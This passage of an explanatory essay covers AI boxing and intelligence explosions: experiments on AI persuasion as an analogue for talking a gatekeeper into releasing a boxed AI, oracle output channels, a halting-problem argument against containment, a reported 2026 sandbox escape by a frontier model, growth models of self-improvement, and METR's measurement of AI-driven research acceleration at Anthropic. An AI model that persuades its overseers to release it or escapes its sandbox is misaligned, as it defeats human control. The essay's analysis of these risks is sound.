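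This is partly because 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest would be about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark, made at most once in a conversation, persuades far less than a sustained argument.

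A boxed AI that answers only technical questions has few chances to bring up its own release, much like the covert assistant. An AI allowed to argue for its release would be in the position of the open persuader. The obvious precaution is to end any conversation that turns to letting the AI out, but the rules of Yudkowsky's game forbid this.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a gatekeeper. Survey participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds about basic income, and nobody had warned them to resist or given them a reason to. Outside experiments, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI's advantage over human persuaders is having the effects one would expect. However, the systems in these experiments were ordinary commercial models following a researcher's instructions. None was superhuman in general or chose when to try to persuade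 someone. The experiments make it much more plausible that a machine could out-argue its gatekeeper, but they provide little evidence about whether it could make a forewarned gatekeeper release it after he had promised not to.

### Every useful answer is a channel

Chalmers called an intelligence explosion inside a simulated world from which nothing escapes a "leakproof singularity". He thought it was either impossible or, if achieved, pointless, because nobody could learn anything from it. The box would also have to keep out information about people, because a machine that knew nothing about them would find it harder to manipulate them. Today's language models fail that condition before they are put in a box, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

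In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a compromise they called an Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle may have the same motive to get out as any other boxed machine. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, add that just letting people read its text carries some risk.

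The risk depends on how much the oracle can say and on what people do with its answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while a page of text carries thousands. An oracle that could only answer yes or no would have a hard time persuading anyone, but 20 such answers are enough to pick out one option from about a million. An engineer who let the oracle make 20 yes-or-no choices about a design would therefore have let it select the design.

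Some answers are safe to use because a machine can check them without understanding them. If mathematicians want to know whether a theorem is true, the oracle can write a proof in a formal language and a simple program can check every step, without anyone reading the proof. The mathematicians learn only one bit, whether the proof passed, and the oracle can't make a false theorem pass unless the checker has a flaw. Drug designs are harder to check because no program can certify that a molecule is harmless. Somebody has to make the oracle's molecule and test it in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it is safe.

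Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. That could work well for a question with one right answer, such as the boiling point of a compound. It would be nearly useless for open-ended requests, because even honest oracles could disagree, just as five honest architects asked to design the best hospital would produce five different designs. The oracles might also share the same fault if developers trained them in similar ways.

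Other restrictions also make the AI less useful. Bloom and Multicore list periodic resets of the AI's memory, which would stop it from spending months trying to win a gatekeeper's sympathy or solve a scientific problem. A laboratory that accepts all these limits gets slower and less useful answers than a rival that doesn't, and it has to keep the limits in place while the rival moves ahead.

### Does a theorem rule the box out?

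A different kind of argument is that safe confinement is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) derives this from the halting problem, which is the problem of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program will finish on a given input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. It runs forever if the checker's output is yes and stops if the output is no. Given its own text, the contrary program finishes exactly when the checker predicts that it won't, so the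 checker is wrong in at least one case.

Now imagine a perfect harm detector, which says for every program and input whether running it would hurt people. Take any program T with input I, and build a larger program:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I in isolation; then do something harmful.

HaltHarm runs the program T and then hurts someone, so it does harm only if T finishes. A detector that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore always tell whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so there is no perfect harm detector. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no procedure could reliably block it when it was about to do harm and let it act otherwise.

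The proof is correct, but it applies only to a detector that must give the right answer for every possible program. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which reports a general consensus that confinement can't last, also notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". Developers need to check only the system they have built, and they can choose to build one that is easier to check.

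The general result may matter little in practice. By a related theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one input, but programmers still write working password checkers. Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss the puzzle of how many marks a very small abstract computer can leave on its memory tape by the time it stops. No method solves the puzzle for every size of computer. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states remained undecided, but in 2024 an online group settled the whole five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

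A detector can also be safe without being perfect. If it blocks every program that it can't prove harmless, it will never let a harmful one through, but it will also block many harmless ones, which is the trade-off between safety and usefulness again. A time limit also helps, because although there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish, we can find out whether it finishes within an hour by running it for that long.

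The proof also assumes that the machine can take some action that harms people. A physical box is meant to remove such actions. A machine that can only print text would have to do harm through its readers, and the halting problem has no bearing on whether they will be deceived, because that is a question about people.

Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which would adapt, take in the state of the whole world and work on problems too complicated for existing verification methods. They may well be right, but this worry is about complexity and would be just as serious if the theorem were false.

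### Who still uses a box?

All these arguments assume that developers want to keep the AI contained, but most developers today want to sell it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and began giving it access to the web within months. Velez and colleagues gave their assistant web search, file uploads and coding help so that it would feel normal to users, and invited people to bring over the preferences their previous assistant had stored. Many systems now also act through their users' own accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to talk with voters.

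Some developers publish their models' weights. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the two models behind Velez and colleagues' assistant, is available to download. A model like that has no gatekeeper to persuade, and anyone who runs a copy can choose what restrictions to set, if any. The developer can't recall the copies if someone discovers a danger later.

An AI can still be partly confined. The harness, the software that runs a model, can limit which files and websites the model can reach, and can ask a person to approve a purchase or the deletion of a folder. That person is a kind of gatekeeper, but much less wary than Russell or McFadzean, whose only task was to say no for two hours. Someone who has given an AI a job wants it finished, and each refusal delays it.

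For a model whose weights are secret, the closest equivalent to the old box is the security around the developer's computers. The model can interact with millions of people outside while the company can still change it, restrict it or switch it off. To escape, the model would have to get a working copy of itself onto a machine the company doesn't control, and it might not need anyone's permission to do that.

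Developers still test new models in something like a real box, a sandbox meant to isolate the model from other systems, and in 2026 a frontier model left one. Such failures are worrying because confinement is least disruptive during testing, when no outside users rely on the model yet and cutting it off causes only some delay. Testing is also when its makers know least about what it can do, and if they plan to publish the weights, it is their last chance to confine it.

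## Under what conditions would self-improvement run away?

Most writers agree that AI can help build better AI, but they disagree about how strong this feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement. According to *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people use the term for any feedback at all. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, or for growth that needs no people. METR asks instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the easy improvements run out.

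### The standard equation

Let A stand for the capability of an AI system on some scale. The usual model is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the pace (it is a rate per year, not the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile). The exponent r determines how much faster a more capable system improves, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and growth is singular, meaning A reaches infinity at a finite date.

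Small differences in r matter enormously after a while. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | 32 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 148 |
| r = 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | infinite |

For r = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + t/5)^5, with t in years. For r = 1.2, it is A = 1/(1 − t/5)^5, which grows without bound as t approaches 5.

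The model can be useful even if no machine will ever be infinitely capable. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works through the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something the model leaves out must make growth depart from the curve before the date when capability would become infinite. But the curve may fit well for a time, and in the last row of the table, capability has risen more than 3,000-fold a year before that date.

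Super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in a finite time either. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × log(A), which could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one contributed a little more as the total grew, because they learned from one another. Starting from about 2.7, with time in years and natural logarithms, A would be 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three, but it would never become infinite.

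### Where r comes from

The exponent can be broken down with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is 0.5, they get only 41% more done, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles. If β is positive, growth therefore can't stay exponential unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

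AI could make the number of researchers rise along with the technology. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and so r = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, growth is super-exponential if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

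Ord points out that this isn't strictly a model of an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for a different quantity in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold, but their values differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent r is 1.3, while Eth and Davidson's r is 2. Below, r always means the exponent, and their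 quantity appears as λ/β.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A new chip, training run or harness can't help with the next one until it is finished. Ord compares this with the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. A continuous model works well enough for the howl because the steps are too short to notice, but in AI research a step can take months or years.

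Suppose each round of improvement takes a month. Only 60 rounds fit into five years, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after five years, however quickly the gains grow from one round to the next. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Singular growth therefore requires the generation time, the length of one round, to shrink towards zero.

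Shrinking towards zero isn't quite enough. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that capability eventually passes every level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Rounds lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on meet the Zeno condition, because infinitely many of them take one year in total. Rounds lasting one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also get shorter, but they don't meet the condition because their total has no upper limit. That total grows very slowly, and a million rounds take about 14 years.

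Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, yet the growth is never singular. In the second, the growth is singular even though the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter than in the first.

Whether a process is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The first process, which is not singular, takes A from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in a little over two years. The second, which is singular, adds only about 69 to A in its first 50 years and reaches infinity after about 101. Ord's theorem makes it less plausible that A would reach infinity at a finite date, but it doesn't make rapid improvement less plausible, and Ord himself warns against drawing that conclusion. If AI made research ten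 times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an example of a shrinking generation time in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and Solomonoff imagined that AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of making them faster. Each doubling would then double the researchers' speed and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In the continuous model, this corresponds to r = 2.

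Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to make and install the new machines. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks but takes a month, as does every later one. After four years the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. From then on their speed grows 4,096-fold each year, so by the end of the fifth year they are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start.

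With a floor of six months, the computers are only 64 times as fast after five years, and their speed quadruples each year. Both floors rule out singular growth, but only the six-month floor would leave people much time to react. The length of the shortest achievable round therefore matters far more in practice than whether growth is singular.

Ord thinks self-improvement loops very likely have some minimum length. The possible loops differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, designing a better training process takes months, and rewriting a harness can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness would soon run out of useful changes if its weights stayed the same.

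He combines these limits into a plausible course for an explosion. At first, human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential again, though at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The physical limits of computing might set that ceiling, but it might also be much lower, set by the best that neural networks can do or by a lack of training data for some skills. So an explosion could happen and still end well short of the all-knowing machine people often imagine.

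A government or company could also impose a floor. Luuk's simulation, in which agents search a pool of ideas for useful ones, includes a version where ten of the hundred possible discoveries need an authorisation that takes time. In the digital world, this cut the very intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. The very intelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for authorisation takes up a much larger share of its time than of the ordinary agent's. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how near they are to a floor.

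### Are diminishing returns too steep?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't adequately supported. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A self-improving system would have to sustain rapid growth for a long time while the problems got harder.

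Economists have measured diminishing returns to research in computer chips. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Sceptics of runaway self-improvement often cite this result.

In Jones's equation, however, the same figures imply a λ/β of roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, because chip density doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times. If better chips had supplied all the labour for designing the next ones, and nothing else had held progress back, it would have sped up despite the diminishing returns. λ/β is much lower for other research. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 if λ is 1, so λ/β is about a third and the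 same feedback would die away.

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion, because the equation already includes them. Thorstad's argument requires β to be larger than λ in AI research, and his opponents' argument requires the reverse. He is right that Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns, which comes from evolution and human brains, can't settle which is larger. Evidence from AI research itself would be much more useful.

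Returns might also fall more steeply than any value of β in the equation allows. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a machine whose speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so that its intelligence grows only slightly faster than in a straight line. The post calls it plausible that designing machines is like playing chess, where adding computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

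The chess comparison has the problem of scale that Chalmers acknowledged. As Ord points out, Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Self-improvement depends on how much a gain helps with the next piece of research, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

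Ord shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't affect whether growth is singular, because if one reaches infinity in a finite time, so does the other. Other changes of measure do affect it. Suppose an AI fails at one task in 100, then at one in 1,000, and finally at none. Its average run of successes rises from about 100 tasks to about 1,000 and then to infinity, while its success rate only rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of tasks an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the average run. It could become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at one range of computer tasks, even if people were still better at learning or inventing things.

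### Do chips and experiments hold everything back?

Building a chip factory takes years, so an explosion that needed new factories couldn't happen in months. This objection applies to some feedback loops more than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three loops: AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. The software loop can run on existing chips, so Eth and Davidson answer the hardware objection by holding the number of chips fixed and asking whether better software alone could sustain the process. In the equation, it could if λ is greater than β.

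But the equation counts only the chips that run AI researchers, and leaves out the chips those researchers need to test their ideas. If a ten-day project includes one day of waiting for an experiment, even infinitely fast researchers would need a day to finish it, so they could speed it up at most tenfold. Adding more researchers might make things worse, since they would all compete for the same chips.

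People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would need less computing power. They could choose more promising experiments, test ideas on small models and stop failing runs early. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. These are good reasons to expect the limit to move, but nobody knows how far. A method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one, and researchers may have to run the large experiment to find out.

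*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a scenario with a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all working to advance AI. Some experts think AI would then make several years of progress in one year, while others think something would block the feedback. The post recommends experiments as the best way to get more evidence. For example, a company could give teams of similar ability very different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. If a team with a tenth of the chips did almost as well, the objection that limited computing power would block the feedback would be much weaker.

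Training a new model causes a separate delay. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that use some of their improvements to shorten training. A method that needs half as much computation can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better model in the same time, but it can't provide both benefits in full. An AI that used every gain for speed would produce the same model faster and faster. They don't claim that training could keep getting shorter forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a limit. Changing the harness or adding a little further training is much quicker than training a new model, but each round probably improves the system less.

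### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, quantified the sceptics' case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His model comes from the Elasticity Institute, a new group of economists that includes Tom Cunningham of METR. The investment firm Paradigm has made a game, *RSI Simulator*, that lets players try out the group's work.

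If we read Naam's estimate as a multiplication factor like Yudkowsky's, each improvement currently leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 further improvements. Including the improvements that those lead to in turn, the total gain is between 11% and 25% larger than the original one. AI would be a useful research tool that speeds up progress, but the feedback would die out.

Besides diminishing returns, Naam relies on evidence about how AI research is going. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises this evidence: data from OpenAI showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process, continued progress would require exponentially more computing power and money, and Naam saw no sign that progress was speeding up. The last point quickly became outdated. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI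 progress had accelerated, and METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. But Garicano and Imas support Naam on the larger question, because they found that each unit of progress costs more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The best reply to Naam is that today's feedback may be a poor guide to the feedback after full automation, because people slow the whole project while they still do part of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of a research project a hundred times faster than people, who do the other 10% at their old speed. The whole project goes only about nine times faster. If AI does 99% of it, the project goes about 50 times faster, and at 100% it goes a hundred times faster. Automating the last tenth therefore adds far more speed than automating the first nine-tenths. A feedback loop that looks much too weak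 today could become strong quite suddenly, even if ideas get no easier to find.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes a similar case based on the number of researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and better software would enlarge that workforce further. GovAI concludes from preliminary evidence that this feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

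How much those millions would achieve depends on λ. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and λ is 1, research output also grows a thousandfold. If λ is 0.5, output grows about 32-fold, and if λ is 0.2, only fourfold. Naam (2026) doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* *Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (Interconnects), likewise predicts that friction and repetition will grow as companies add agents and computing power. Copies of one model may be especially prone to repetition, since they are likely to have the same ideas and overlook the same ones. But they can share code and results far more quickly than a thousand people can.

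The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is more optimistic about what automated researchers could do. Patel argues that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, as in programming contests and well-defined mathematics. AI research also produces answers that can be checked, and Patel estimates that AI already works about ten times faster than people. The comparison is strongest for tasks such as making code run faster, which a computer can test in seconds. Checking a new way of training large models takes much longer, because someone has to train a large model with it. How well the argument from mathematics applies to AI research therefore still depends on how many experiments the research needs.

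### What are the current estimates?

In the most direct attempt to estimate λ/β for AI software, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which spans the threshold, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Much of this rests on their judgement, because nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research.

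To see how wide that range is, suppose λ is 1 and AI researchers need six months for their first doubling of software efficiency. If λ/β is 0.4, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes four years, so progress soon slows. If λ/β is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and modeled efficiency becomes infinite after four and a half years. If λ/β is 3.6, this happens after 15 months. A minimum generation time would keep efficiency finite in the last two cases, but progress still wouldn't slow as it does in the first.

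Even perfect historical data might not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. When the number of researchers and the quality of software both grow steadily, many pairs of values with the same ratio fit the data equally well. The speed of an explosion depends on more than that ratio. For example, λ/β is 1.2 both when λ is 1 and β is 5/6 and when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, but the exponent r is 1.17 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The data also come from human researchers, whose numbers have never grown a thousandfold in a year.

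Naam's figure doesn't directly contradict Davidson and Houlden's, because his estimate describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, while theirs assumes that people do none. Both could be correct, in which case progress would speed up only modestly until automation was nearly complete, and then much more. Many researchers consider the possibility of runaway self-improvement serious enough to act on without better estimates. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and have urged governments to act.

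### Could measurements show an explosion coming?

Early data would probably not show which curve AI capability is following. In the first table, A after one year is 2.5, 2.7 or 3.1, depending on whether r is 0.8, 1 or 1.2. After five years, A has reached 32 if r is 0.8 and gone to infinity if r is 1.2. An error of about 10% in measuring capability at year one would be enough to confuse neighbouring cases, and real measures of AI capability are much rougher than that.

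More accurate measurements wouldn't remove the problem. Ord shows that singular growth depends on how the speed of improvement varies with capability at every level, including levels no system has yet reached. A process with r = 1.2 up to some level might hit a ceiling just above it, and one with r = 0.8 might speed up sharply once AI took over the last task people had been doing. Nobody can rule out either change using data from before it happens, unless they assume the curve's shape.

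Rising growth rates are not a reliable sign of singular growth either. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year. Capability would still be finite on every later date if the pattern continued, though many people would take the first year for the beginning of an infinite spike.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten the generation time.

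## How far has AI begun to speed up its own development?

An intelligence explosion requires that AI helps with AI research, that this help makes AI progress faster, and that the faster progress leads to further acceleration. People often conflate these three claims. If AI lets a researcher prepare an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, it has clearly helped. But if the experiment then waits a week for available chips, the company's models may improve hardly any sooner. Even if they do improve sooner, the speedup might happen once and not lead to another.

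### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough measurement so far. It covers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

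Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. METR considered the figure very uncertain and said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have been surprising.

The public evidence is mostly an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about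 equally well.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models, falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes those from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One possible reason, METR suggested, is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

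Unreleased models strengthen the case that AI progress has lastingly sped up. From public models alone, a sceptic could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic produced Mythos, a much more capable Claude model, and otherwise kept its earlier pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. METR had the internal models' scores but did not ask to try the models.

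Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said that confidential details could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore check the argument from AECI, which allows a wide range of estimates, but not the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on an estimate near 2. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they ideally would. It also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

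### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

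Suppose the old rate of progress was one unit a year and the new rate is two. If AI supplies 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 units a year without it. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, slightly less than the headline figure.

That is close to what Anthropic reported in August, when its public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

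A trend can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, seemed to be responsible, since they were improving two to three times as fast as other models. They don't explain METR's result well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well within METR's baseline period. But a later improvement in training methods could have had a similar effect, and the public evidence can't rule that out.

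### How much does AI help researchers?

Measuring how much AI helps one person is hard. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate its benefits. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. The researchers thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considered their data very weak evidence of how much.

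A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measures the gain from using one model instead of the other, so the gain over working with no AI could be much larger. It also covers only one task, which suits AI well because anyone can check the answer by timing the program.

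Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that researchers' total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's condition is hard to meet, because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

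Staff estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much its best internal model sped up their own work, and on average they said it made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

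Anthropic's earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos also met with doubt. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that the figure would mean Anthropic could do just as well without any AI if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, Redwood thought a gain this large was very unlikely.

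### Why a twelvefold gain might only double progress

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how the polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and the overall rate of progress doubles, better methods must contribute three times as much as before (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, so tripling that rate takes nine times as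 much labour.

Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times at this stage. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside.

The calculation depends heavily on its starting figure. Under the same assumptions, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, labour would need to be only about 2.6 times as productive using METR's lower figure of 1.3, but 25 times as productive using its upper figure of 3. The calculation still shows how individuals can make large gains while the company makes a much smaller one, so a poll showing a twelvefold gain is not evidence that models are improving twelve times as fast.

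### Can AI do the research itself?

AI does extremely well at the parts of AI research that a computer can score. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

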